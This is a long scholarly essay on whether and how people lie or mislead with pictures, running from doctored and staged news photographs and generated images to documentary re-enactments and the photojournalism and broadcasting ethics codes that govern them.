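Participants clearly rated the pictorial lies as lies, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those for spoken lies. It made no difference whether the character had doctored the photograph or had misrepresented what an accurate one showed. Participants gave significantly different ratings to the pictures that only misled, but these were closer to the ratings for pictorial lies than to those for misleading remarks.

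The last result complicates the others. Viebahn suggests that people may distinguish less sharply between lying and misleading when the communication is pictorial. A defender of the traditional definitions could say that participants used "lie" loosely when they judged pictures, which would also have raised the ratings for doctored photographs. But that doesn't easily explain why they still distinguished the two kinds of picture, with the answer "misleading but not lying" available throughout. Someone who defends an accurate but misleading photograph with "I only showed them moving in" will probably get less sympathy than someone who defends a misleading sentence in the same way.

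### How an accurate picture can support a false claim

A boy who has skipped school can send his mother a photograph of himself in class that he took the day before. The photograph is unedited and accurately shows where he was when he took it. Viebahn calls this a target-lie, and calls Martha's doctored picture of a kiss a content-lie.

The content of a picture is, roughly, how it shows things to be, and its target is the situation it is about. In the simplest case, a person who asserts something with a picture claims that the target is as the picture shows it. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) argue in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion* that an assertion can be indirect in its content or its target, which is how people can use accurate, unedited pictures to assert something false.

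Suppose a friend asks a man how his camping holiday is going, and he replies with a photograph of a collapsed tent in the rain. The picture shows only a tent, but he uses it to assert that the holiday is going badly, which is indirectness in content. If he put the tent back up within ten minutes and is having a wonderful time, his assertion is false even though the picture is accurate. The boy's photograph involves indirectness in target, because it shows yesterday's classroom and he uses it to make a claim about today's.

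Lewerentz and Viebahn also use indirectness in target to explain why some true assertions seem fishy. Suppose the boy really is in school today but sends his mother yesterday's photograph because his camera has broken. What he tells her is true, yet she could reasonably complain if she found out, probably because she took the photograph as a trace of today's classroom.

Repurposing of this kind doesn't require advanced technology. In *Misinformed by images*, a review of research on pictures and belief, Newman and Schwarz point out that real photographs can mislead when people reuse them from another context or choose them to give a slanted impression. An investigator who finds the original of a repurposed photograph can show what its target was. A generated picture may have no original, and the person who presents it supplies the target.

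### Photographic speech acts

A related approach starts from speech act theory, which J. L. Austin and John Searle developed to describe what people do with words. A man who says "I will cook dinner tonight" utters a sentence, and by uttering it he may also make a promise. Austin called the utterance a locutionary act and the promise an illocutionary act. In the 1970s Søren Kjørup and David Novitz extended the theory to pictures. A notice saying "High voltage!" and a drawing of a lightning bolt can both serve as warnings. People have to learn what the words mean, but they recognise the bolt much as they would a real one. They then use the context to work out what somebody is doing with the drawing.

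Bátori (2018), in *Photographic Manipulation and Photographic Deception*, argues that photographs are a special case. Someone who presents a picture as a photograph intends viewers to interpret it as one, and viewers then treat it by default as a trace of its scene. Bátori compares this to speech, where we know that people sometimes lie but assume they are sincere until we have reason to doubt them. He thinks that knowing photographs are easy to edit is not enough to change the default. However, he wrote before anyone could generate a photorealistic street scene by typing a sentence, so his claim may no longer hold.

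In Bátori's view, manipulation need not deceive, and in one sense nobody can avoid it. A photographer cannot make a print without setting its contrast, and a phone's software adjusts many such settings before its owner sees the picture. Black-and-white photographs misrepresent the colour of almost everything in them, but viewers understand this and form no false beliefs about colour. Wanda Wulz's *Io Gatto* (1932) combines a woman and a cat by multiple exposure, but anyone can see that it is a montage, so nobody believes that the creature it shows was real.

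Viewers can be deceived when they cannot detect a relevant change from the picture or its context. In an earlier paper for the European Society for Aesthetics (2015), Bátori imagines a company that fires an employee, John, a few days after an important event. The newsletter has only one photograph of the event, so its editor has John carefully erased from it. Readers take the result for an ordinary photograph and have no way of knowing that they shouldn't.

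Photographers can also deceive without altering the picture. The winner of the 2009 Wildlife Photographer of the Year competition lost his prize when it emerged that the wolf he had photographed leaping over a fence at night was trained. The picture showed accurately what the wolf looked like, but viewers of wildlife photography assume that nobody arranged the scene.

Bátori's theory helps to explain why it is wrong to pass off a generated picture as a photograph even when the event is real. Anyone who does so misrepresents where the picture came from. Bátori makes a similar point about Chuck Close's *Big Self-Portrait* (1968), a painting that looks like a photograph. Once viewers learn that it is a painting, they no longer assume that its details depend on how Close looked. Close did not deceive anyone by painting in this style, but a dealer who sold the work as a photograph would deceive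 the buyer.

### Whether the caption does the asserting

Sonesson (2019) reports in *On the feasibility of pictorial statements* that scholars from widely different traditions often assume there can be no pictorial statements. On this view, pictures only show things, and the people who write captions make the assertions.

One of Bátori's own examples supports the sceptics. In September 2015, during the refugee crisis, László Balogh photographed a man, a woman and a baby on the railway tracks at Bicske in Hungary, with policemen around them. On one interpretation, the police were about to separate a family and the man was trying to protect his wife and child. On another, the man was a stranger who had attacked the woman, desperate to make the authorities let him travel on to Austria, and the police were protecting her. The photograph is compatible with both. An editor who knowingly published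 it with the wrong explanation would deceive readers, but the false claim would be in the explanation.

The sceptics are right that a picture asserts nothing by itself, but the same is true of a sentence. "He's fine" asserts nothing in a grammar exercise, and nobody can tell who "he" is without context. People make assertions by using sentences in particular circumstances, and it is not clear why they couldn't use pictures in the same way. Martha sent the doctored picture of the kiss without a caption. A sceptic who says that Nora mentally supplied one, such as "Look what happened", concedes that a person can make an assertion without writing or speaking any words.

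It is harder to say how much someone asserts with a picture. A sentence about a kiss can leave out everything else, but a photograph of one also shows the wallpaper and the colour of Paula's coat. If Martha changed the wallpaper to hide a join, it would be odd to accuse her of lying to Nora about the wallpaper. In *Can we lie with pictures?*, Mirow (2022) agrees with Viebahn that people can lie with pictures, but argues that questions about the content of those lies remain open.

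Image models can now draw legible text, which has also made it harder to separate a picture from its caption. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test set of AI-generated misinformation, includes pictures whose claims a viewer can read without a caption or web page. The researchers wrote a short false claim for each of these pictures, had GPT Image 2 draw it as part of the scene or layout, and added signs of circulation such as cropping or compression. A sceptic can easily accept these examples, since the false claim may come from the words in the picture rather than from what it depicts.

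*False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a picture can take a position. It gave image models a claim and told them to express a judgement of it in a single picture, not to "merely illustrate the claim without taking a position". The models could use composition, symbols, labels or readable text. Another model graded each picture using both the image and its extracted text, to avoid missing cues such as symbols and layout. But a red cross over a scene is a conventional sign much like a word, so this doesn't show that somebody can make an assertion with a plain photorealistic scene, for which Martha's photograph is better evidence.

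### One flooded street in four places

Suppose someone asks an image model for a photorealistic picture of a small-town shopping street under brown water, with the water up to the door handles of the parked cars. The user supplies no reference picture, and the street does not exist. The same file then appears in four places. (Whether the model itself could count as a speaker is a separate matter.)

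Suppose a publisher puts an AI-generated picture of a flooded street on the cover of a novel. The publisher asserts nothing about any real street, because readers know that the cover of a novel illustrates a story. The same picture on the cover of a memoir about a real flood would be different, because readers might reasonably take it for a photograph of the event.

A magazine prints an AI-generated picture of a flooded street, without a caption, beside an essay on climate change. The essayist may claim that towns like this one will flood more often, but the editor who chose the picture claims at most that floods can look like this. The picture will mislead some readers into thinking it is a photograph. Even so, the editor can deny having claimed that this street flooded. That denial is much weaker if the nearest paragraph describes a recent flood in a named town, because readers will take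 the picture to show that town.

A resident posts the AI-generated picture of a flooded Main Street on social media with the caption "Main Street today". She is asserting that the street is flooded today, and if she knows it is dry, she is lying. She cannot plausibly deny making the claim, even if she never called the picture a photograph, because she presented it as showing the state of the street.

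This case also raises a difficulty for the view that only captions make claims. The words "Main Street today" contain nothing false and would suit a photograph of a dry street equally well. They identify what the picture is about, but only the picture shows a flood. Even if the caption is short for "Main Street looks like this today", which is false, a reader still has to look at the picture to find out what that sentence claims.

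What the resident knows also matters. If a friend sent her the picture and she believed it, she has asserted something false without lying. If Main Street really is flooded and she knows it, she has told the truth about the flood but has still passed off an invented picture as a record. A neighbour who uses the picture to judge whether he can drive through the water could make a serious mistake, because the depth it shows came from the model.

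Finally, the picture appears in a news feed with no caption. How readers should take it depends largely on who posted it. If the local newspaper did, readers will reasonably take it as a record of a recent flood nearby, and the newspaper has asserted that there was one. The excuse "We only posted a picture" would be little better than it would have been for The Mirror. The newspaper could still deny having said which street flooded, or on which day.

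If the account belongs to a stranger who posts a mixture of news, jokes and AI art, it is much less clear that the stranger has asserted anything. The stranger may be honest in saying "It was just something I made", but someone who hoped that people would believe in the flood could use the same excuse, and an outsider may be unable to tell the difference. A user who shares the stranger's post can make García-Carpintero's excuse, that she was only passing on a picture, with more justification than Martha could. The platform's ranking software may then place the picture between two genuine reports of flooding, without anyone choosing to put it there. A viewer who scrolls past all three may come to believe that the street flooded, although nobody has asserted that it did.

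## Staged, altered and fabricated news photographs

Readers take an uncaptioned picture in a local newspaper as a record partly because they expect the newspaper to follow rules about pictures. Photographers and editors worked out those rules in a long series of disputes about real photographs, after some photographers staged scenes and others altered their pictures. Now an image model can generate part or all of a news picture. Staging, altering and generating pictures can leave a reader with the same false belief, but they leave investigators with very different amounts of evidence.

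### A body moved at Gettysburg

Alexander Gardner reached the Gettysburg battlefield on 5 July 1863, two days after the fighting ended. The next day he photographed a dead Confederate soldier near the rocks called Devil's Den. He and his assistant, Timothy O'Sullivan, then moved the body to a stone wall between two boulders and photographed it again, with a musket leaning against the wall. *The true story behind the Gettysburg sharpshooter*, a US National Archives post by the curator Bustard, describes the captions Gardner published. Gardner wrote that the man was a sharpshooter who had died slowly, thinking of his family, and that the body and gun were still there when he returned in November.

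Nobody penalised Gardner, because for almost a century nobody noticed that his photographs showed the same corpse in two places. The illustrator Frederick Ray pointed it out in a 1961 magazine article. In 1975 the historian William Frassanito compared the photographs with the modern battlefield and estimated that Gardner and his colleague had moved the body 40 yards, later revised to 72. The gun was probably a prop, since a sharpshooter was unlikely to have used one like it and relic hunters would have taken any rifle long before November.

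The photograph still records a dead soldier, a wall and some rocks. It misrepresents the occasion, because according to Frassanito the man did not die at that wall and was not a sharpshooter. Much of the falsehood is in the caption, which describes a slow death that nothing in the picture shows.

The picture also contains enough information to correct its caption. Scott Fink, writing for HistoryNet, rejects a popular belief that the soldier was a living model, because the slightly open eye, swollen face and shrivelled hands are signs of early decomposition. Fink also took a "2" stencilled on the haversack as a clue that the soldier belonged to the 2nd Georgia Infantry. That regiment lost a private named John Rutherford Ash on 3 July, and Fink thinks an 1850s photograph of Ash shows the same face. The resemblance is weak evidence by itself, because another family had claimed the soldier as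 Andrew Hoge, who also looked like him but whose regiment was nowhere near Devil's Den.

The photographs do not show the order in which Gardner took them. In 1998 the artist James Groves argued that Gardner took the pictures at the wall first, in which case the most famous one may show the man where he fell. Fink disagrees, but both rely on the same few plates. There is a similar dispute about Roger Fenton's two Crimean War photographs of a road near Sevastopol, one with cannonballs on the road and one without. The documentary film-maker Errol Morris discusses Susan Sontag's charge that Fenton put the cannonballs there for the picture. If Fenton photographed the empty road second, someone may have cleared the cannonballs away.

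Mathew Brady, Gardner's former employer, began photographing at Gettysburg around 15 July, after the burials, and had an assistant pose as a dead soldier. Fink finds the posed photographs unconvincing, but Brady's views of the battlefield received most of the recognition at the time. The posed photographs show a living man lying on the ground, so staging can invent a death as well as relocate one.

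### A steer's skull and a real drought

In May 1936 Arthur Rothstein, a US government photographer, came across a steer's skull on cracked earth in South Dakota. In a 1964 interview quoted in Luminous-Lint's *Steer Skull, Badlands, SD*, he said he made "photographic exercises" with it, studying the texture of the bone and soil and the changing light as the sun went down. He moved the skull and photographed it at several places in the Badlands. In August the Associated Press released one of the pictures as a symbol of the drought that was driving farmers from their land, according to the Bronx Documentary Center's *Arthur Rothstein*.

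The Fargo Forum, a North Dakota newspaper, called Rothstein's photograph of a steer skull a fake. According to Finnegan's *Image Vernaculars* (2002), the paper's editor argued that the steer could not have died in the current drought, that Rothstein had used the skull as a "moveable prop", and that the cracked ground was an alkali flat, which is common in the region. The editor concluded that the government wanted the drought to look worse than it was. Time reported, in a passage reprinted by History News Network, that someone put scores of copies of the Forum on President Roosevelt's train when it reached Bismarck on a tour of the drought areas. The reporters on the train spread the story nationwide. Morris recalled in an interview published by WHQR (2011) that some critics alleged Rothstein had brought the skull from Washington. The affair almost ended the government's photography project.

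Moving the skull is what people remember, but it was probably the least misleading part of the episode, since a skull proves as little about a drought in one spot as in another. The larger problem was that a photographic study from May went out months later as evidence of a drought that, as Rothstein recalled, became serious around June and July. In Viebahn's terms, the picture had the wrong target. Rothstein blamed the person who sent it out. In the part of the interview on Luminous-Lint, he said this person knew nothing about the West and took the skull for a symbol of the drought. If so, that person misled readers without lying to them.

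The drought was real, so a reader who concluded from the picture that the Dakotas were dry was right, but had a poor reason for thinking so. The same is true of someone who concluded from the Bahrain fake that the naval base had been hit.

### Changing the picture afterwards

In 1982 National Geographic moved the pyramids of Giza closer together in a photograph to fit the magazine's vertical cover. The pyramids were real, but the gap between them did not match what the camera had recorded.

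In 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the Los Angeles Times published a composite by Brian Walski. He had joined two photographs taken seconds apart to improve the composition (SDPB, *Great Depression Photo Still Sparks Debate*, 2021). Two such frames may differ by little more than a turned head or a raised hand, but in a war picture readers can tell from those details who was threatening whom. A composite shows the details in a combination that never occurred. As with Walton's example of Lincoln in a pasted hat, we see the parts but do not see them together.

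An altered picture can also repeat something the camera recorded. In 2006 Reuters distributed a picture of Beirut in which the photographer had copied and darkened real smoke to exaggerate the damage from bombing. The picture misrepresented how much smoke there was.

Viewers are less likely to suspect that something has been removed from a photograph, because most of what remains may be a genuine trace. In 2007 a photographer at the Toledo Blade, an Ohio newspaper, lost his job for doctoring 80 images, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. The US National Archives, which holds Gardner's Gettysburg photographs, displayed a picture of the 2017 Women's March in which it had blurred or altered at least four protest signs. It apologised after complaints. The Society of American Archivists called the alteration "fraudulent and deceptive".

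Organizations also impose sanctions other than dismissal. News agencies withdrew a family picture of the Princess of Wales in 2024, and in 2015 World Press Photo disqualified Giovanni Troilo from its large annual contest for press photographers.

Sometimes an editor misleads without adding, moving or removing anything. In June 1994 Time darkened the police photograph of O.J. Simpson for its cover. The editors said they wanted to bring out the drama of a sports hero's fall, but critics saw a judgement of guilt, and many African Americans saw another in a long line of demeaning images. Finnegan reports that some journalists instead complained that Time had not altered the picture enough. They argued that readers would not have taken the cover for the police photograph if it had looked more like a painting. The same advice would help anyone who commissions an AI-generated illustration for a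 news story.

### Generated tears in a real arrest

Image models make it easy to replace one feature of a photograph and keep everything else. In January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the arrest showing Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. About half an hour later, according to CBS News, the White House posted a version in which she appeared to be crying, with a caption calling her "a far-left agitator". The altered image carried no watermark or other sign of alteration, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

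The digital rights group EFF quotes an investigation by The New York Times, which ran both pictures through a detection system. The system classed Noem's picture as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's version. The newspaper then asked two AI systems, Gemini and Grok, to alter Noem's picture, and the results were nearly identical to the White House's version.

Most of the altered picture is still a trace of the arrest. But we have to consider each feature separately, as with Magnus's Lincoln, and the tears don't record light from the scene. They also made the picture worth posting. Readers could learn from either version that Levy Armstrong had been arrested, but the White House's version would mislead them about how she reacted.

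A White House spokesman called the altered arrest picture a "meme". The administration had posted many AI-generated images before, but *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) contrasts this realistic picture with the cartoonlike ones. Viewers would not mistake a cartoon for a record of an arrest. The excuse would have been more convincing if the alteration had been crude enough for viewers to see the joke, or if Noem had not just posted the real photograph of the same moment.

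### What photographers' organisations forbid

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body, condemned the White House's picture in a statement that PetaPixel reprinted in *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026). The NPPA can do little more than protest in such a case, because its code applies to visual journalists and the people who manage them.

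The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) approved its first statement of principle on digital manipulation in November 1990 and added it to its bylaws in 1995. Under that statement, it was wrong to alter a photograph's content "in any way that deceives the public". Under the present code, reproduced in *National Press Photographers Association Best of Photojournalism 2026*, photographers should resist staged photo opportunities and not intentionally influence events while photographing them. The code also forbids manipulating images in any way that "can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". This wording is broader because a picture can mislead without anyone intending it to, and "can" also covers a picture that an editor catches before publication.

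The NPPA code does not mention AI. Neither does the line about technology that the Society of Professional Journalists added to its own code in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*. Tijerino argues in *Photojournalists call for new ethical guidelines to address changing media landscape* that the NPPA wrote its code for another era and that the ban on manipulation, though still crucial, does not resolve photographers' present dilemmas. This criticism seems too strong for altered photographs. The tears in the arrest picture would clearly break a rule against misrepresenting subjects, whatever software produced them. The code gives less guidance on pictures generated from nothing, because it mostly concerns how to photograph people and edit the results. Ruthie Hauge, a newspaper photo director whom Tijerino interviewed, sees no place for AI images in photojournalism.

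Under the NPPA's 2026 contest rules, entrants may not add, move or remove objects at the scene, arrange a situation that is not already occurring, or ask people to repeat something they did earlier. They may pose portraits if the caption identifies them as portraits. The rules also bar all use of generative AI to create, add to, remove from, expand or alter an image, on the principle that its content "is locked at the moment it is recorded". Another version of the rules, NPPA's *Visual Integrity*, does not mention AI but forbids extending a photograph beyond its original edges with any tool, so the ban on generative expansion needed no new principle.

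World Press Photo introduced its first rule against manipulation in 2009 and began to require original camera files in 2014, as it recounts in *Why manipulation matters*. It then disqualified 20 per cent of its finalists for breaking the rules on post-production, according to Adorama's *World Press Photo Addresses Ethics of Digital Photo Manipulation*. In 2015, after sixty years, it published its first code of ethics. PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Now Has a Code of Ethics* (2015) gives the original text, which told entrants not to alter a scene by "re-enacting or staging events".

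The organisation has since relaxed this rule. World Press Photo's *Code of ethics* for the 2026 contest forbids staging or recreating events with the intention to mislead. It allows a deliberate re-enactment that serves a clear purpose if the photographer explains it, and the caption must disclose any direct influence over the scene. The 2015 code would probably have excluded Rothstein's photograph of the skull, and the NPPA's contest rules still would, because he moved an object. Under World Press Photo's present code, he might be able to enter it with a caption saying that he had moved the skull and when he took the picture.

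The rules on altering a picture afterwards make no such exception for honest captions. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* forbids adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects within the frame. It accepts only single frames, which rules out montages like Walski's and also harmless stitched panoramas. Photographers may crop out extraneous details, remove dust from scans and adjust colour within limits. If a change of colour or contrast significantly alters the content, the jury decides whether the picture stays in the contest.

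For AI tools, the test is whether they introduce information that the camera did not capture, or remove information that it did. The 2026 rules, set out in World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures*, treat the main cases as follows:

- All photographs must come from a camera. A generated image, or any use of generative fill (which has a model draw a selected part of the picture), means automatic disqualification.
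- AI enlargers such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI are also out, because they invent detail in order to sharpen and enlarge.
- Software may reduce noise, adjust levels or help to select an object, up to a limit that the organisers and jury set.
- Smartphone pictures are eligible only in standard mode, which excludes portrait mode and HDR, a setting that merges several exposures.

The difference between reducing noise and inventing detail is a matter of degree, because a program that cleans up a dark photograph also has to estimate what the camera failed to record clearly. World Press Photo deals with this by comparing each finalist's entry with the original file. A photographer who used too much noise reduction can still show what the camera recorded, while someone who entered a generated picture would have no original file to provide.

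World Press Photo had intended to make an exception for generated images in its Open Format category, but reversed the decision in November 2023 after several days of criticism, as it announced in *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories*. It later dropped the category from the 2025 contest. For the 2027 contest, World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions* repeats the ban on generative fill and fully generated images. The organisation calls a photograph "a record of a physical moment" in a passage quoted in TechYes' *Prestigious photo contest answers what is a photo*. This definition makes sense for a press contest, though it is narrower than the newer theory of photography, under which Duault's finger-painted self-portrait counts as a photograph even though it is not a record.

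### Whether fabrication is only staging by other means

Someone could accept all these rules for press photographers and still think that AI fabrication is just another form of staging. Much of the argument for this view comes from Morris, who was talking about older photographs. In the interview about Rothstein, which Michigan Public (2011) also published, he called it a "fantasy" that photographers could ensure truth by leaving a scene alone, and said that no photograph is unposed. Even a photographer who touches nothing has to decide where to stand, what to leave out and when to press the shutter. In a conversation with Weschler, Morris said that truth and falsity are properties of language, so no photograph is true or false.

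Finnegan's work suggests why a staged photograph and a generated picture can be equally persuasive. Finnegan says that photographs rely on a "naturalistic enthymeme", an argument in which viewers supply the unstated premise that a photograph shows things as they are. They have learned to do this from a culture that prizes realistic pictures, and they can do the same for a generated picture that looks like a photograph.

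The photograph in which Brady's assistant posed as a dead soldier strengthens the comparison with AI-generated images. It shows no real death, and neither does a generated picture of a dead soldier at Gettysburg, so a reader who believes either one makes the same mistake. An AI-generated picture with an honest caption would deceive fewer people than Gardner's photograph did with a false one. Gardner wrote that his picture showed "the blank horror and reality of war", and someone who generates a picture of a famine could make a similar excuse, that real famines look like that.

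This argument is largely right about how people deceive with pictures. Using a real corpse gave Gardner no better excuse for misleading readers, and many people would think it made his conduct worse. But the argument overlooks what a photograph can prove. Even if Morris is right that photographs are never true or false, they can still be evidence. A footprint isn't true or false either, but it can show that someone walked across a flower bed. The photographer's choices don't remove this kind of evidence, just as a footprint still shows the shape of the shoe when a detective photographs it and ignores another.

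A staged photograph still proves that something was in front of the camera. Fink can try to identify the man at the wall because the man existed. The Fargo editor could argue that the steer had died before the drought and that the ground was an alkali flat, because the steer and the ground were real. If a model had generated the skull, the question of when the animal died would have had no answer. Brady's picture proves much less than it seems to, but it shows that a man lay down there, and a historian could try to identify him.

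This evidence may be of little use to the people whom the picture deceives. Readers in 1865 wanted to know how a sharpshooter had died, and they could not learn this from Gardner's photograph. It took 98 years for anyone to publish the discovery that he had moved the body. The evidence also depends on knowing that the picture is a photograph, so good fakes make staged photographs weaker evidence, as they do accurate ones.

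Staging a photograph also takes more work than faking one with AI. Gardner needed a battlefield, a body and an assistant to help move it. Anyone who stages a news event today needs a place and usually some people, who may later reveal the staging. The New York Times reproduced the tears with only Noem's photograph and a request to a chatbot. AI lets far more people attempt a deception, with fewer witnesses, though it doesn't make an individual deception worse.

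A partly generated picture falls between the two. Anyone who doubted the tears could compare the White House's version with Noem's, which matched it in every important respect except the face. If the White House had instead posted a wholly generated picture of an arrest, there would have been no original to find, and a doubter would have needed other evidence to establish whether there had been an arrest at all.

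## Re-enactments in news and documentary film

Documentary film-makers regularly stage events, which press photographers' codes forbid. When nobody filmed a crime, for example, a director may hire actors to perform it. The footage records real people in a real place, but the people are actors and the place may be in another state. Re-enactments don't record the events they are about, but few viewers would say that this makes them all fakes, and philosophers of film have tried to explain why.

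### What the film-maker vouches for

Gregory Currie, one of Walton's critics, came close to the strict view. He held that the images in an ideal documentary represent only what the camera recorded, so an acted murder is at best a non-documentary passage in an otherwise documentary film.

In a 1997 essay, Noël Carroll proposed a broader category, the film of presumptive assertion. The makers of such a film intend viewers to take its content as something the makers assert, and viewers do so partly because they recognise this intention. They usually recognise it before the film starts, from a listing, a poster or the name of the series. Carroll calls the assertion presumptive because it may be insincere. A propaganda film full of lies still belongs to the category, which is why people can accuse its makers of lying. Makers of these films take on the usual obligations of people who make factual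 claims, such as having evidence. They can meet them with actors, maps or cartoons, because Carroll's definition doesn't restrict how they make the pictures.

In *What a Documentary Is, After All* (2005), Carl Plantinga argues that this leaves out much of what documentaries do. A film can show how a hospital ward looks and sounds without stating any particular claim about it. Plantinga therefore describes the typical documentary as an "asserted veridical representation". Its makers openly signal that viewers should believe the film's claims and rely on its pictures and sounds when forming beliefs about the subject. In some cases they also signal that a shot approximates how the event looked, sounded or felt.

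The words "in some cases" leave room for re-enactment. A director can vouch that two men met in a car park at midnight, and offer the acted scene as a fair guide to how dark it was, without suggesting that the actors look like the men. Viewers then have to work out which features the director vouches for. They had the same problem with the wallpaper in Martha's doctored picture of a kiss, but in a re-enactment they have it throughout the scene.

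Robert Flaherty's *Nanook of the North* (1922) is an early film that gave viewers little help in recognizing re-enactment. Flaherty had Inuit hunters in northern Quebec hunt walrus with harpoons, although they normally used guns, and had them build an igloo with one side open to let in light for the camera. Viewers could learn about an older technique from the hunt, but those who thought these men still fed their families that way in the 1920s were wrong, and Flaherty had not told them that he was re-creating the past. On Plantinga's account, the fault is that Flaherty didn't signal the re-enactment, whereas on the strict view the staging itself would be the fault.

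### *The Thin Blue Line*

Errol Morris built his documentary *The Thin Blue Line* (1988) around re-enactments that contradict one another. In November 1976, Robert Wood, a Dallas police officer, pulled over a car, and someone inside shot and killed him. A jury convicted Randall Dale Adams, largely on the word of David Harris, a teenager who had spent part of that day with him. Morris came to believe that Harris had fired the shots. He interviewed both men, the detectives and several supposed witnesses, and filmed actors performing the shooting repeatedly.

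In one re-enactment, Wood's partner, Teresa Turko, stands behind the stopped car, as procedure required, while in another she is still sitting in the patrol car when the shooting starts. They can't both be accurate, and viewers gradually realise that Morris is staging what people said happened. He asserts that a witness gave a certain account, which can be true even if the account is a lie. A newspaper does much the same when it prints a quotation without endorsing it.

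However, an acted scene is a riskier way to quote someone than a sentence. A reader of "she says that Adams was driving" can't easily miss "she says". A shot of a man like Adams at the wheel looks the same whether the director believes the witness or thinks she invented the story. Morris makes up for this by repeating the scene, changing it and playing it alongside the interviews, but someone who saw only one version couldn't tell that there were others.

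The film's most damaging evidence is a genuine recording, whereas the re-enactments are not evidence about who shot Wood. Morris's camera had broken before his last interview with Harris, so he recorded only sound. When he asked how Harris could be sure that Adams was innocent, Harris answered that he was the one who knew. Morris played the tape over shots of a tape recorder. In 1989 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals threw out Adams's conviction, and he went free.

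### ABC's simulation of Felix Bloch

A nightly news programme has much less time to teach viewers how to interpret a staged scene. On 21 July 1989 ABC's *World News Tonight* reported that investigators suspected Felix Bloch, a senior American diplomat, of spying for the Soviet Union. While the correspondent described Bloch handing over a briefcase, viewers saw one man pass a briefcase to another. ABC had staged the scene with stand-ins and given it the grain and running clock of surveillance footage.

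The Los Angeles Times' *Viewers Found to Confuse TV Entertainment With News* called the scene an "unlabeled simulation". ABC blamed a production error for the missing label, and its anchor, Peter Jennings, apologised on air. Prosecutors never charged Bloch.

A label would have corrected viewers who mistook the scene for surveillance footage, but it would not have changed the fact that the scene showed a suspicion as fact. ABC's correspondent could use words such as "allegedly" to convey what investigators suspected, but the footage showed the man handing over the briefcase without any such qualification. Morris might have filmed a second version in which nothing changed hands, whereas ABC showed only the version that matched the accusation.

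The same newspaper article reported a survey taken that August. Only 17 per cent could identify Bloch, but 33 per cent said they had seen the re-enactment or heard about the controversy. The public was also sharply divided over whether news programmes should re-enact events at all, even with clear labels.

Like ABC, NBC News used dramatic re-creations of events, on a programme called *Yesterday, Today and Tomorrow*, until it dropped the technique in November 1989. The network conceded that criticism had played a part, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, and moved the programme to its entertainment division. *Just the Facts, Please*, an editorial in the Los Angeles Times, said the programme had belonged there in the first place. It argued that using actors to stage events under the guise of presenting facts virtually removes the line between news and entertainment.

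In Carroll's terms, NBC changed what viewers would presume. That remedy is sensible for a news bulletin, where a re-enactment may last a few seconds and follow genuine footage of a fire. It would be too strict as a rule for all factual work, because it would also rule out *The Thin Blue Line*, which used actors to cast doubt on a false account.

Even a careful re-enactment can mislead through details nobody meant to assert. In 1990 a local American station, Channel 39, re-enacted a police shooting for its regular "Crime Watch" reports. The Los Angeles Times' *TV Re-Enactment of Police Shooting Angers Officer* quotes a critic named Berglund, who said viewers get a "stronger impression" from a re-creation than from a description. Berglund gave the example of re-enacting a night-time incident in daylight. Even if every action were correct, a viewer judging a police shooting could badly overestimate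 how well the officer saw what a suspect was holding.

### How the SPJ's wording has changed

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, has had a rule about re-enactments since at least 1996. Its 1996 code told journalists to avoid "misleading re-enactments or staged news events" and said, "If re-enactment is necessary to tell a story, label it." The code also required labels on montages and photo illustrations. It forbade distorting the content of news photographs or video, but always allowed journalists to enhance an image for technical clarity.

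In 2014 SPJ cut all this to two sentences, which told journalists never to "deliberately distort facts or context, including visual information", and to "clearly label illustrations and re-enactments". The new labelling rule was simpler and covered more kinds of illustration. But journalists no longer had to ask whether a re-enactment was necessary, a question that would have become more useful once a model could generate one in minutes. The ban on distorting pictures also now applied only to deliberate distortion, although the 1996 code had also singled out deliberate distortion in a more general line about accuracy. If ABC really left off the label by accident, the Bloch scene would break the 2014 rule on labels but might not break the rule on distortion.

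The society began its next revision in October 2025, and AI was one of the main reasons. The committee kept the term "AI" out of its draft so that the wording would not become outdated, according to CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026). Instead, the committee expanded a line in the 2014 code that said "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy". Under the draft, speed, technology and medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness, and journalists are "ethically responsible for their work" whatever tools they use. The draft also addressed fabricated images, according to an Associated Press story that the Free Speech Center published as *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026).

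The society's board endorsed the revision on 25 September 2026. In early October, 93 per cent of the members who voted approved it, the society announced in Editor & Publisher's *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics*. The SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) lists machine-generated content among the subjects the revision addresses.

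The line about tools makes producers responsible for what a generated re-enactment shows. A producer who asks a model for a robbery scene and broadcasts it with a gun that no witness mentioned cannot blame the model. The line is less help in deciding how large a label should be or how long it should stay on screen, and the committee did not intend the code to answer such questions. On the form it used to collect comments, SPJ explained that the code generally identifies issues as ethical ones without solving them, and that an annotated online version would offer fuller guidance. The code is voluntary, so a broadcaster that ignores it faces only criticism.

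### British rules on reconstructions

British broadcasters usually call a re-enactment a reconstruction. Under the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, a reconstruction should normally rest on a substantial body of evidence that others can verify, and viewers should be able to recognise it as a reconstruction. Producers can signal this with a caption, a spoken explanation, or cues such as slow motion or a change of colour. News programmes should not normally stage reconstructions of current events, because they might confuse the audience.

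The Bloch scene would have fared badly under these guidelines even with its label, because it concerned an investigation still in progress and its grain and clock were misleading about how it was made.

Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, is more concerned with a programme's effect than with the techniques used to make it. Its Broadcasting Code forbids factual programmes from materially misleading the audience, and a separate section requires due accuracy in news. The Code has no general rule that reconstructions must be labelled. Its privacy section mentions dramatic reconstructions by name, in a rule that broadcasters should try to reduce distress to victims and relatives when revisiting traumatic events.

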